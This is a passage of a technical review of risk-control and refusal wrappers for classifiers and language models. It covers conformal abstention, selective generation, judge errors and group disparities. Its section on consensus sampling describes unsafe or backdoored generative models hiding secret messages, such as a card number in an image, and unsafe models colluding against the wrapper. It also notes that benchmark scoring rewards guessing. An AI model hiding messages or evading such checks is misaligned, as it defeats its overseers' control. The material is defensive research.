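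The safe policy must also have tried the relevant actions. If it never takes action C, the capped policy gives C a probability of zero at every β, so the wrapper will never try C, even if C is better. The wrapper can adopt rare actions, but only slowly. Suppose the safe policy took C in one of 1,000 cases and none of the cases ended in failure. At ε = 0.05, the wrapper can raise C's share from 0.1% to only about 5%, because a single case is little evidence about C's risk. The next round would then have about 50 times as many cases with C, so the share could grow further. A safe policy that takes more varied actions therefore gives the wrapper more room to improve.

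The safe policy must have a risk of at most ε. If its risk is close to ε, the wrapper may be unable to improve on it. For example, with 50 failures in 1,000 cases, the safe policy's corrected risk is 5.1%, so at ε = 0.05 the wrapper keeps the safe policy. A user who sets a high ε can treat almost any existing policy as safe, but the guarantee is then correspondingly weak. The guarantee also holds only on average over situations and calibration samples.

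### Replacing a reference model

A wrapper can also limit how much its error exceeds a reference model's, without limiting the error itself. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026), the safe default is a model that takes a lot of compute, and the wrapper replaces it with a simple model where the simple one is good enough. The *degradation* on a case is the simple model's absolute error minus the default's, and a *violation* is a degradation above a tolerance τ.

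If the true value is 70 and the expensive model predicts 69 while the simple one predicts 67.5, their errors are 1 and 2.5, so the degradation is 1.5. This is a violation at τ = 1 but not at τ = 2. If the models instead predict 60 and 59.5, the degradation is 0.5, so the case counts as safe even though both predictions are off by at least 10. The guarantee limits how often violations happen but not how large they are.

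A small classifier, the *gate*, estimates from the input whether the simple model will stay within the tolerance. The gate runs before either model, and the wrapper uses the simple model if the gate's score is above a threshold. This saves compute because the more demanding model doesn't run on those inputs. The threshold is set on calibration data with the binomial bound used for selective risk. The aim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of the cases sent to the simple model violate the tolerance.

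Uddin and colleagues tested this on 35 datasets about neural network training, where the task was to predict a network's accuracy from its settings. The compute-intensive model was a random forest with 1,500 trees, and the simple one was a single decision tree. The next table shows the averages for ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, with about 300 calibration cases per dataset.

| Tolerance τ | Violations if the simple model handled everything | Share sent to the simple model | Violations among those |
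|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 24% | 15% |
| 1 | 26% | 45% | 14% |
| 2 | 18% | 66% | 12% |

At τ = 2, the simple model would have met the 20% target on average without a gate. The gate is more useful at τ = 0.5, where it cut violations from 34% to 15% while sending only a quarter of the cases to the simple model.

The proof has a gap because the search can test many thresholds without correcting for their number. It starts at the most lenient threshold and accepts the first one that passes. Uddin and colleagues argue that no correction is needed because the order is fixed, but that is true only if the search stops at the first failure, as in *Learn then Test*. This search continues after failures, so any of the lenient thresholds it tests could pass by luck.

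In the tests at ε = 0.1, the gate sent cases to the simple model in 34 of the 210 combinations of dataset and tolerance. The violation rate exceeded the target in 7 of those 34 (21%), which Uddin and colleagues attribute to small samples. This result doesn't contradict the stated guarantee, because combinations in which the gate sent nothing count as successes under it, so the failure rate is only 7 in 210 (3%). The 21% is still more relevant to a user whose gate does send cases to the simple model.

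### Consensus sampling

The wrappers above need a default that the user knows is acceptable. A user with several generative models may believe that most of them are safe without knowing which ones. Inspecting their outputs may not help, because a model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image. This technique is called *steganography*, and for some schemes nobody can feasibly detect the message from the image alone.

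Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use the models' probabilities instead. If one model produced an output that the others would have produced with similar probability, the output is about as safe as theirs. Their algorithm takes k models, the number s that the user believes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. Each round goes as follows:

1. The wrapper picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it.
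2. It asks every model for its probability of producing that output.
3. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities divided by the average of all k.

If the wrapper accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. Suppose that k = 3, s = 2, and the three models assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 to an output. The two smallest average 0.025 and all three average 0.05, so the wrapper accepts the output with probability 0.025/0.05 = ½. If the probabilities are 0, 0 and 0.3, the wrapper never accepts the output, because only one model could have produced it.

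This limits risk by bounding the probability of returning any given output. Each round proposes an output with its average probability across all k models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so a round returns the output with probability equal to the average of its s smallest probabilities. There are at most R rounds, so the whole procedure returns it with at most R times that probability.

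Now take any set of unsafe outputs. For each output in the set, the average of the s smallest probabilities is no larger than the average over any particular s models, including the s models that are safest overall. Adding up over the set gives

risk ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models

The argument holds for every set of outputs, so the user doesn't have to define which ones are unsafe. It also holds however the other k − s models behave.

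Let Z be the probability that a single round accepts an output. Z equals the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give an output, summed over all outputs. The rounds are independent, so the wrapper abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. If R = 100, Z = 0.05 and the safe models have a risk of one in a million, the wrapper's risk is at most one in 10,000, and it abstains in 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of cases.

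The factor R overstates the risk when the wrapper is likely to accept something before the last round. Kalai and colleagues show that the exact worst-case factor is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which is never more than 1/Z. They also prove that no other method can lower the abstention rate without raising this factor. The table uses the same Z and safe-model risk.

| Rounds R | Chance of abstaining | Risk bound with factor R | Risk bound with exact factor |
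|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 10 in a million | 8 in a million |
| 50 | 7.7% | 50 in a million | 18 in a million |
| 100 | 0.6% | 100 in a million | 20 in a million |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 1,000 in a million | 20 in a million |

The method also limits the information an unsafe model can hide in each response to log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 6.7 bits at R = 100. Leaking a 67-bit credit card number would therefore take at least ten responses, but the model could still leak the whole number over time because the limit applies to each response separately.

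### Why overlap matters

The risk bound always holds, but the wrapper is useful only if Z isn't tiny. Z depends on the *overlap* between the safe models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 20%, then Z is at least 10%, whatever probabilities the third model assigns. Kalai and colleagues' bound on abstention requires a safe majority. With s = 1, one unsafe model can make the wrapper abstain every time.

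Small differences between models add up over long outputs. If one model writes random bits with a 50% chance of a 1 and another with a 52% chance, their overlap is about 87% for 64 bits, 11% for 6,400 bits and 0.1% for 25,600 bits. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments, published in 2023, in which Vyas and colleagues found very little overlap between real language models even when the training methods were identical.

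More rounds can't make up for this. If Z is one in a million, reducing abstention to 1% takes about 4.6 million rounds. The risk bound for safe models with a risk of one in a million is then 99%, which is useless.

Kalai and colleagues suggest increasing overlap by keeping answers short or tightly specified. For yes-or-no decisions, overlap is the same as agreement. They also suggest letting a small model that is unlikely to hide anything write the final output, with hints from larger models. They leave testing these ideas to future work.

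### Tests with hidden messages

One experiment used strings of 64 random bits from two safe sources and one unsafe source. Each bit had a 50% chance of being 1 in the first safe source and a 52% chance in the second. The unsafe source hid a message of up to 16 bits in each string. Over 20,000 trials per setting, the wrapper suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones, because safe sources rarely produce a long message by chance. For a 16-bit message and five rounds, the formulas give about a 6% chance of abstaining and a one-in-30,000 chance of returning the message.

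The other experiment used images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model, for 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources produced ordinary images, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number one time in three. Consensus sampling never returned one for any of the prompts. Its abstention rate was 37% with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

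These results are weak evidence of how the method would work with different models. The two ordinary sources were the same model with the same prompt, so they overlapped perfectly. The unsafe source was also easy to reject, because it gave its own image a probability of 1 and all others 0. In this setup Z is ½, so the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. The results are consistent with those rates, given the small sample. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check.

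The method also assumes that at least s models are safe for the given prompt. It works best against a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a few models, because the attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models to defeat the method. It is less useful against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, because some jailbreaks work on many models.

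### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an output. If all R rounds fail, it takes up to s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the probabilities from the k − s models that rate that output most likely, and it returns the output with the largest total. The paper claims that this makes the system more useful and safer.

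The proven risk bound has an extra term of at most (1 − Z)^R, the chance that all rounds fail. The paper treats this term as negligible because Z is above zero, but that holds only if RZ is large. With R = 100 and Z = 0.05, the term is 0.6%, about 60 times the original bound of one in 10,000. When overlap is very low, the term is close to 1 and the bound gives no protection.

The final selection can also favour the attacker. In the image experiment with two rounds, both rounds would fail 25% of the time, and in eight out of nine such cases at least one rejected image would contain a hidden number. The selection rule would return such an image because one model gives it a probability of 1. The new method would therefore return a hidden number about 22% of the time, while the original would almost never do so. This figure is calculated from the published rule. The rate falls with more rounds,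 to about 4% with four.

The paper's tests used simulated probabilities based on three Qwen models, and an attacker fully controlled the unsafe models. It reports that safe models produced 77% of all final outputs on average, compared with 13% for the original method, which abstained 76% of the time. The next table counts wrong releases separately, which changes the comparison. It derives them from the reported rates, counting any output from an unsafe model as an error.

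| Setting | Method | Abstains | Joint error | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 72% | 8% | 28% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 83% | 16% | 91% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 0% | 32% | 32% |

The reliable version has lower selective risk, but it releases about twice as many outputs from unsafe models. If abstentions are harmless and each unsafe output does damage, the original version is safer. Counting every output from an unsafe model as unsafe is also crude, because consensus sampling is designed to accept such an output when the safe models could have produced it too, and that output may do no harm.

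## Do refusal guarantees work for language models?

Refusal guarantees hold for language models under the same assumptions as for classifiers, but they limit only the errors caught by the person or model that grades the answers. A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so a program can compare its prediction with the true label. A language model can word a right answer in many ways, so someone or another model has to decide whether it agrees with the reference answer. An exact comparison would mark "Tom Felton" as wrong if the reference answer were "Thomas Andrew Felton".

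Confidence is also harder to measure. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. If every token has a probability of 98%, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 90% and an answer of 100 tokens has a probability of 13%, even if both answers are equally likely to be true. Many methods instead ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree, because invented facts tend to vary between answers. But this can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

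### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, combined an agreement score with conformal risk control. They used Google's Gemini Pro, and their wrapper works as follows:

1. The model answers the question once by always picking the most likely next token, then ten more times with random sampling.
2. The same model compares the first answer with the other ten. The *match count* is the number that agree. The *expected match count* comes from a single prompt asking how many agree, and averages the possible replies by the probability the model gives each one.
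3. The wrapper releases the first answer if the score reaches a threshold, and refuses otherwise.

The threshold comes from calibration questions with known answers, and the guarantee limits joint error.

The tests used 4,000 puzzles about a person's schedule from the Temporal Sequences dataset and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The table shows results with the largest calibration sets. Its last column, which the paper doesn't report, is average joint error divided by average coverage.

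| Dataset and target | Confidence score | Joint error | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 66.9% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 3.8% | 38.6% | 10% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Expected match count | 8.2% | 88.3% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Log-probability | 8.4% | 78.1% | 11% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 34.7% | 20% |
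| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 6.2% | 45.6% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 14.2% | 88.5% | 16% |

Joint error stayed below the target in every row. Agreement gave much higher coverage than the answer's log-probability on the puzzles, where answers are often long, but not on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

The TriviaQA results also show that a limit on joint error can mean little to a user. Without refusals, Gemini Pro answered roughly 20% of the questions wrongly. With the expected match count as its score and a 10% target, the wrapper refused two thirds of the questions, and about 20% of the released answers were still wrong. The test set had only 200 questions, so this selective risk is uncertain by several percentage points. The wrapper met its target by answering less often, with no sign that it picked better answers. An ideal score would have met the same target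 by refusing only about 10% of the questions, all of which the model got wrong.

The plain match count did worse, refusing every question at the 10% target when it had 300 or more calibration questions. Judging from the averages for smaller calibration sets, even the strictest threshold that released any answers did so for about 81% of the questions, with a joint error of about 12%. This means the model repeated many of its wrong answers in every sample, so no threshold on agreement could separate them from the right ones.

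The paper also tested variants meant to hold with 95% confidence over the calibration sample, but some of the reported results can't come from the stated formulas. A model that errs on 10% of questions has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right, so ten correct answers can't establish a 10% error rate with 95% confidence. With ten calibration questions and a 10% target, a valid method must refuse everything. But one variant refused only 0.4% of the puzzles and had a joint error of 12.3%. The results for ordinary conformal risk control don't have this problem. At a 5% target, for example, it correctly refused everything until it had at least 19 calibration questions.

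### Selective generation

*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) controls selective risk instead. It counts an answer as correct if the answer *entails* the reference answer, that is, if the reference must be true whenever the answer is. So "Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy" counts as correct even though the reference gives the actor's full name.

The simpler version of their method applies the binomial bound for selective classification to answers that people have labelled for entailment. Because such labels are expensive, the main version also uses questions without them:

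1. People label some of the model's answers as entailing the reference or not.
2. An existing entailment classifier scores the same answers. The method sets a cut-off on this score so that, with high probability, the classifier passes only a limited share of wrong answers.
3. The classifier labels the remaining answers, 10,000 in the main experiment.
4. The method combines both sets of labels into an upper bound on selective risk, and looks for a confidence threshold that brings the bound to the target.

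The confidence score can be the answer's probability, its agreement with other samples, or both, each with its own threshold. If no threshold reaches the target, the method reports the lowest bound it can achieve.

The tests used Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with a target error rate of 25% and 98% confidence. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the wrapper released 73.3% of the answers, and 15.9% of those were wrong. With Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, it released 31.7%, and 6.9% of those were wrong. A version that accepted only exact matches couldn't certify the target for either model. A version that used only human labels released about the same share of answers, 75.4% and 29.6%, so the main benefit of the extra data was to reduce the number of human labels needed by a quarter.

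Both models are old, and a 25% error rate is too high for most uses. The labels are also more lenient than the definition. One of the paper's examples of a correct answer says that a film came out in 2008, which doesn't entail the reference date of December 25, 2008. The classifier is lenient in the same way, because its score measures only whether an answer contradicts the reference.

### When the judge is wrong

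If a judge makes mistakes, the true number of errors among released answers is

errors the judge reports + wrong answers it passes − right answers it fails

Lee and colleagues build their bound by limiting each of the three terms in this identity. Without those limits, the true error rate can be higher or lower than the certified rate. Suppose a wrapper releases 1,000 answers and the judge marks 50 as wrong, which matches a certified error rate of 5%. If all 50 are wrong and the judge passed another 30 wrong answers, the true rate is 8%. If the judge passed no wrong answers, but 20 of the 50 it marked as wrong were right, the true rate is 3%.

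A judge's error rate can be a share of all released answers or of only the wrong ones. If the true rate of wrong answers is 8%, then 80 of 1,000 released answers are wrong, and the 30 that the judge passed are 3% of all the answers but 37.5% of the wrong ones. If the judge passed only 3% of the wrong answers, a measured rate of 5% would mean a true rate of about 5.2%, so the judge's errors would barely matter.

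Refusals can make the judge's errors a bigger problem. Suppose the judge marks wrong answers as correct on 3% of all questions, and the wrapper releases 40% of its answers. If the base predictor was confident in all of those wrong answers, the wrapper releases them all, and they make up 7.5% of the released answers. The true selective risk could then be 12.5% when the certified risk is 5%. This is most likely when the judge and the base predictor share misconceptions, for example because they are the same model.

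Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their judge by hand on 100 answers per dataset. For TriviaQA, they counted an answer as correct if it contained at least half of the reference's words, and this rule made no mistakes. The same rule made 13 mistakes on the schedule puzzles, so there they used Gemini Pro to rate how similar each answer was to the reference and counted ratings of 7 or more as correct. This reduced the mistakes to four. Adding one worst case, as in conformal risk control, gives 5 in 101, so the true error rate is on average at most about five percentage points above the measured one. The measured joint error of 3.5% on the puzzles could therefore be as high as 8.5%. At 66.9% coverage, the selective risk would then be almost 13% instead of 5%.

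Another way to limit the judge's mistakes is to let it refuse. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) puts a wrapper around a language model that grades answers. The wrapper sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation, and the judge refuses if it is still uncertain. The binomial bound then limits the error rate among accepted verdicts. The observed error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested, and coverage was higher than with a single mode. The method needs access to the judge's internal scores, which many commercial models don't provide, and the paper leaves subjective grading to future work.

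*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to do part of the judging in mathematics. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement means the same as the original question. The paper's certificate therefore covers the whole process, including the translation into Lean and the search for a proof. It applies only while every part stays fixed, so changing the model or the translation step requires a new calibration.

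### Removing claims instead of refusing

A long answer often contains both true and false claims, and refusing it discards the true ones as well. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the doubtful claims and keep the rest. In their tests, GPT-4 did all the language work:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into separate claims.
2. It writes five more answers to the same question and counts how many of them contain each claim.
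3. The wrapper removes the claims whose count is below a threshold, and the model merges the others into a new answer.

For each calibration answer, the method finds how high the threshold must be to remove every false claim. If an answer's claims have counts of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the claim with a count of 3 is false, the threshold must be above 3. The method then uses the split conformal prediction rule to choose one of these values as the threshold. With 50 calibration answers and ε = 0.2, it chooses the 41st lowest. A new answer then has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claims after the removal.

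Under this condition, even one false claim makes the whole answer count as an error, so it is stricter than the medical question-answering experiment's limit on the average share of false claims. An empty answer counts as correct in both cases.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For short biographies from FActScore, about a quarter of GPT-4's answers contained no false claims. The wrapper raised this share to about 80% by removing about half of the claims. It raised the share by about 15 percentage points on Natural Questions by removing a quarter of the claims, and by about as much on mathematics problems by removing a tenth.

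In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the wrapper dropped his date of birth and three award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. Most of the shortened biographies were still informative. The measured share of correct answers had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points between random splits of the data, although much of that may be noise because each split had only 25 test answers. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' earlier labels.

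Removing claims works less well when the claims depend on each other. In one of the mathematics problems, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It got the second term wrong and gave the sum as 3i instead of i. The wrapper kept only the correct steps for the other two terms, which didn't answer the question. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), which adapts the approach to reasoning, calls the original score "independent" because it treats each claim separately.

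A wrapper can also step in while the model is still writing. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, estimate for each possible next token the probability V that the finished text will be safe, and block tokens for which V is below a threshold c. Their main guarantee limits unnecessary interventions. If the unfiltered model writes a safe text with probability p, the filter interferes with at most this share of the safe texts:

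c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, as the text grows. Among texts that end up safe, these odds start at (1 − p)/p and never rise on average. By Ville's inequality, they therefore have at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times their starting value. When V falls below c, the odds are above (1 − c)/c, so setting k to the ratio of (1 − c)/c to the starting odds gives the bound.

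If V is exact, the filtered text is also safe with probability at least c. With p = 0.99, a threshold of 0.5 interferes with at most 1% of the safe texts but guarantees only a 50% chance of safety. Raising the threshold to 0.95 guarantees a 95% chance but raises the limit on interference to 19%. In practice, V is an estimate, so Einbinder and colleagues calibrate c on safe texts with conformal risk control. This again limits unnecessary interventions but doesn't restore the guaranteed minimum probability of safety.

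### When a target can't be certified

Most certificates proposed for language models in 2026 limit selective risk with the exact binomial test and correct for the number of thresholds tried. They differ mainly in the confidence score. *I-CALM* (2026) uses the confidence that the model reports and tests 101 thresholds. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tests 23 rules for deciding when to answer. Among the rules that pass, it can choose the cheapest one with at least 60% coverage instead of the one with the highest coverage.

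The correction requires more data. For a 5% target at 95% confidence, the minimum number of released answers without an error rises from 59 to 120 with 23 rules, and to 149 with 101 thresholds. The Lean paper's alternative is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and test only that threshold on another. This avoids the correction but leaves fewer cases for the test.

The correction covers only the thresholds on the list. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which certifies answers from models with a fixed reasoning budget, notes that its guarantee covers one declared combination of model, subject area, budget and error target. A developer who certifies 20 combinations, each at 95% confidence, can therefore expect up to one false certificate on average, without being able to tell which certificates are false.

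These methods may also find no threshold that passes. In that case, *I-CALM* refuses every question, while *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) returns a null result. A null result is more useful than silently refusing everything, because the user learns that the model and its confidence score can't meet the target and can then look for a better score or accept a higher ε.

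Part of the cost in refusals doesn't depend on the method. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a minimum. If a model's error rate is μ, any wrapper with a selective risk of at most ε must refuse at least this share of cases:

(μ − ε)/(1 − ε)

The minimum refusal rate assumes a perfect score, with which a model would withhold only wrong answers. In the paper's example, the task is to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text, with a target error rate of 10% among the answers given. A model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24%, so it must refuse at least 15.6% of cases. A model with 3 billion parameters had an error rate of 42%, so it must refuse at least 35.6%.

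A lower target for selective risk raises the minimum share of questions a model must refuse. If a model would get 28% of questions wrong by answering all of them, it would have to refuse at least 24% to reach a selective risk of 5%, even with a perfect confidence score.

Real wrappers refuse more than the minimum for two reasons. The first is that the score ranks some wrong answers above right ones. The second applies only when answers can be partly wrong. For example, if every answer had a loss of 0.24, no selection could bring the average down to 0.10, so the wrapper would have to refuse everything instead of the minimum of 15.6%.

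### A model's own refusals

Even without a wrapper, language models decline some questions because of their training or instructions. These refusals carry no guarantee, because nobody has set a threshold for them or tested them against a target error rate.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, measures how well language models decline to answer when they should. Its 20 datasets include questions that have no known answer, rest on false premises or leave out necessary information. Larger models among the 20 tested were hardly better at declining. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem. The models tested are now more than a year old, so these figures may not describe current ones.

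In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang blame hallucination partly on how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. It would score about 20 points by guessing on all of them, with about 80 wrong answers, and zero by declining. A developer who selects models by this score will therefore favour those that guess.

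"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks state a confidence level t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model then gains on average from answering only if its probability of being right is above t. This is Chow's rule with a refusal penalty of 1 − t.

One objection is that a better incentive doesn't improve the model's estimate of p. If the model is confidently wrong, it will still answer under the new scoring, just as it passes an agreement threshold when it repeats the same mistake in every sample. The right penalty also depends on the use. Someone looking for ideas may want a guess with a 20% chance of being right, but a pharmacist checking a dose would not. A penalty in training sets one tradeoff for everyone, while a wrapper lets each user choose a different ε for the same model.

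A model that declines on its own can also make a wrapper's figures misleading. Suppose the wrapper releases 600 responses, of which 150 say "I don't know" and 27 are wrong. If the judge counts the 150 as released and not wrong, the selective risk is 4.5%, which meets a 5% target, but the error rate among the 450 real answers is 6%. The evaluation therefore has to count the model's own refusals together with the wrapper's when setting the threshold and when reporting coverage.

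## Which harms does an average guarantee leave uncovered?

All the guarantees so far limit an average, whether over cases, calibration samples or a long run. A wrapper can stay within such a limit even if most of its errors fall on the same few people, or if one error does damage that no number of correct answers can make up for. The guarantees also do not cover harm caused by refusing.

### A guarantee for each patient

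Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for example by 10–15 mmHg. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall could still be wrong for every patient under 25. If those patients make up 4% of the total, the ranges only need to be right for 99% of the others to reach 95% overall.

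Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can fix this by guaranteeing 95% coverage for each patient given that patient's own features. If the features vary continuously, the range would have to be infinitely long on average for almost every patient.

The same reasoning applies to a wrapper. Suppose there are two classes, the joint error must be at most ε for each input under any distribution, and no earlier patient had exactly the same features as the new one. In a tiny region around those features, the true label could always be 0 or always be 1, and the calibration data would almost certainly look the same either way. The wrapper therefore behaves the same way in both cases. It can answer "1" with probability at most ε, in case the truth is 0, and "0" with probability at most ε, in case the truth is 1. At ε = 0.05, it answers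 at most 10% of the time, and those answers may be no better than guesses. If the limit applies to selective risk instead, the wrapper has to refuse every case.

A user can avoid this result by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes. Data on other patients are then informative about the new one, and some methods approach the target for each patient as the sample grows, though they reach it only in the limit. But the user can't check the assumption for every patient. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that many recent methods aim for a guarantee that is stronger than an average one but weaker than one for each input.

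### A guarantee for each group

One compromise is to require 95% set coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A simple way to achieve this is to use sets that miss the truth in at most 0.5% of all cases. Even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the population, the miss rate there is at most 5%. But such sets can be very large.

Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must cover every possible group of that size. This is roughly because labels may depend on the inputs in such fine detail that the dependence looks like noise. The inputs whose prediction sets miss the true label then form a group with a miss rate of 100%. If these inputs make up 1% of the population, adding any other 9% gives a group of the required size with a miss rate of at least 10%.

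Users rarely care about such artificial groups. If they name a few groups in advance, they can calibrate a separate threshold for each one. This would have exposed the high error rate for children in the earlier hospital example. Separate thresholds require more calibration data. To certify a 5% selective risk in each of 20 groups, with 95% confidence that all the certificates hold, the user needs at least 117 error-free predictions per group, about twice as many as for a single certificate. If a group makes up 1% of patients, collecting 117 predictions for it takes about 11,700 randomly chosen cases, even if the wrapper refuses none of them.

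When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues' method gives each patient the widest range required by any named group that contains the patient and has enough calibration data. If the ranges are ±4 mmHg for women, ±6 for diabetics and ±9 for people under 25, a young diabetic woman gets ±9. The method also works for infinitely many groups, such as all sets of patients within some distance of a given one, if the collection of groups has a small VC dimension compared with the number of calibration cases. Finding the widest range may then take a lot of computation.

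### How refusal can widen gaps between groups

A wrapper that refuses uncertain cases may help some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the correct label. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

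As the wrapper refused more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group did not always rise. On MultiNLI, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. The gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour from photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

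Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the confidence score if the prediction is right and minus the score if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the cases with margins near zero. They prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, removing these cases raises accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if accuracy starts below 50%. The table shows two invented groups whose margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

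| Average margin | Accuracy without refusals | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 | Coverage at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The second group gets fewer answers, and a larger share of them are wrong.

A gap between groups might be a side effect of making fewer predictions. To check this, Jones and colleagues compared each wrapper with a benchmark that released the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picked them at random, regardless of group. The wrappers did considerably worse than this benchmark on the worst group, so their confidence scores were adding to the gap.

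Training the models with *group distributionally robust optimization* shrank the gap. This method minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. As these models refused more cases, accuracy in the worst group consistently rose at about the benchmark's rate. However, the method requires a group label for each training case, and it changes the base predictor, which a wrapper is supposed to leave alone. The tests also used older models, so the gaps may differ in size for current ones.

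### Limiting refusals in each group

Separate thresholds can keep the error rate low in every group, but the wrapper may then refuse almost everyone in a group on which the predictor does badly. Casacuberta and Kanade, in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, therefore limit refusals as well. Their *multigroup selective classifier*, for tasks with two classes, meets two conditions:

- The joint error over the whole population is at most ε.
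- In each named group, the number of refusals exceeds that of the best comparator for the group by at most a fraction ε of the whole population.

A comparator consists of two rules from a simple class, such as small decision trees. One rule never wrongly predicts 1, and the other never wrongly predicts 0. The comparator answers when the two rules agree and refuses otherwise. Each group can have a different best comparator, but a single wrapper has to perform about as well as each of them on its group.

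The construction starts from a model whose predicted probabilities are calibrated overall and correct on average wherever a rule predicts 1 within a group. The wrapper answers when the probability is below ε or above 1 − ε, and refuses otherwise. Suppose the best comparator for a group correctly predicts 1 on a set of cases. Every true label in that set is 1, so the model's average probability there must be close to 1. Few of these cases can have a probability low enough for the wrapper to refuse them.

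Both limits are weak for small groups because they are shares of the whole population. With 10,000 cases and ε = 0.01, the wrapper may make up to 100 errors and 100 extra refusals, all of which could fall in one group. Each limit then comes to 2% of a group of 5,000 people but 50% of a group of 200. Guaranteeing 5% in the smaller group would take ε = 0.001, the same value the simple method needs to cover every tenth of the population. Unlike the simple method, the wrapper also limits refusals.

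That limit also depends on comparators that never err. If labels are noisy, the best comparator may refuse everyone, and the limit then allows the wrapper to do the same. Casacuberta and Kanade tested their algorithms only on synthetic data, so it is unclear how much coverage the method would give real groups.

### Rare disasters

A target of 5% or 1% is useless for an error that should happen once in a million cases. If a wrapper releases n independent predictions without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is the value p at which

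(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. Certifying a rate of one in a million therefore requires about three million labelled cases with no errors. A single error raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. The German breast-screening study covered less than a sixth of the three million. The labels must also be almost perfect, because a judge that marks a wrong answer as correct once in 10,000 cases could miss a hundred times the permitted number of disasters.

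Even when the error rate is very low, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of uses. The next table gives this chance, assuming errors are independent.

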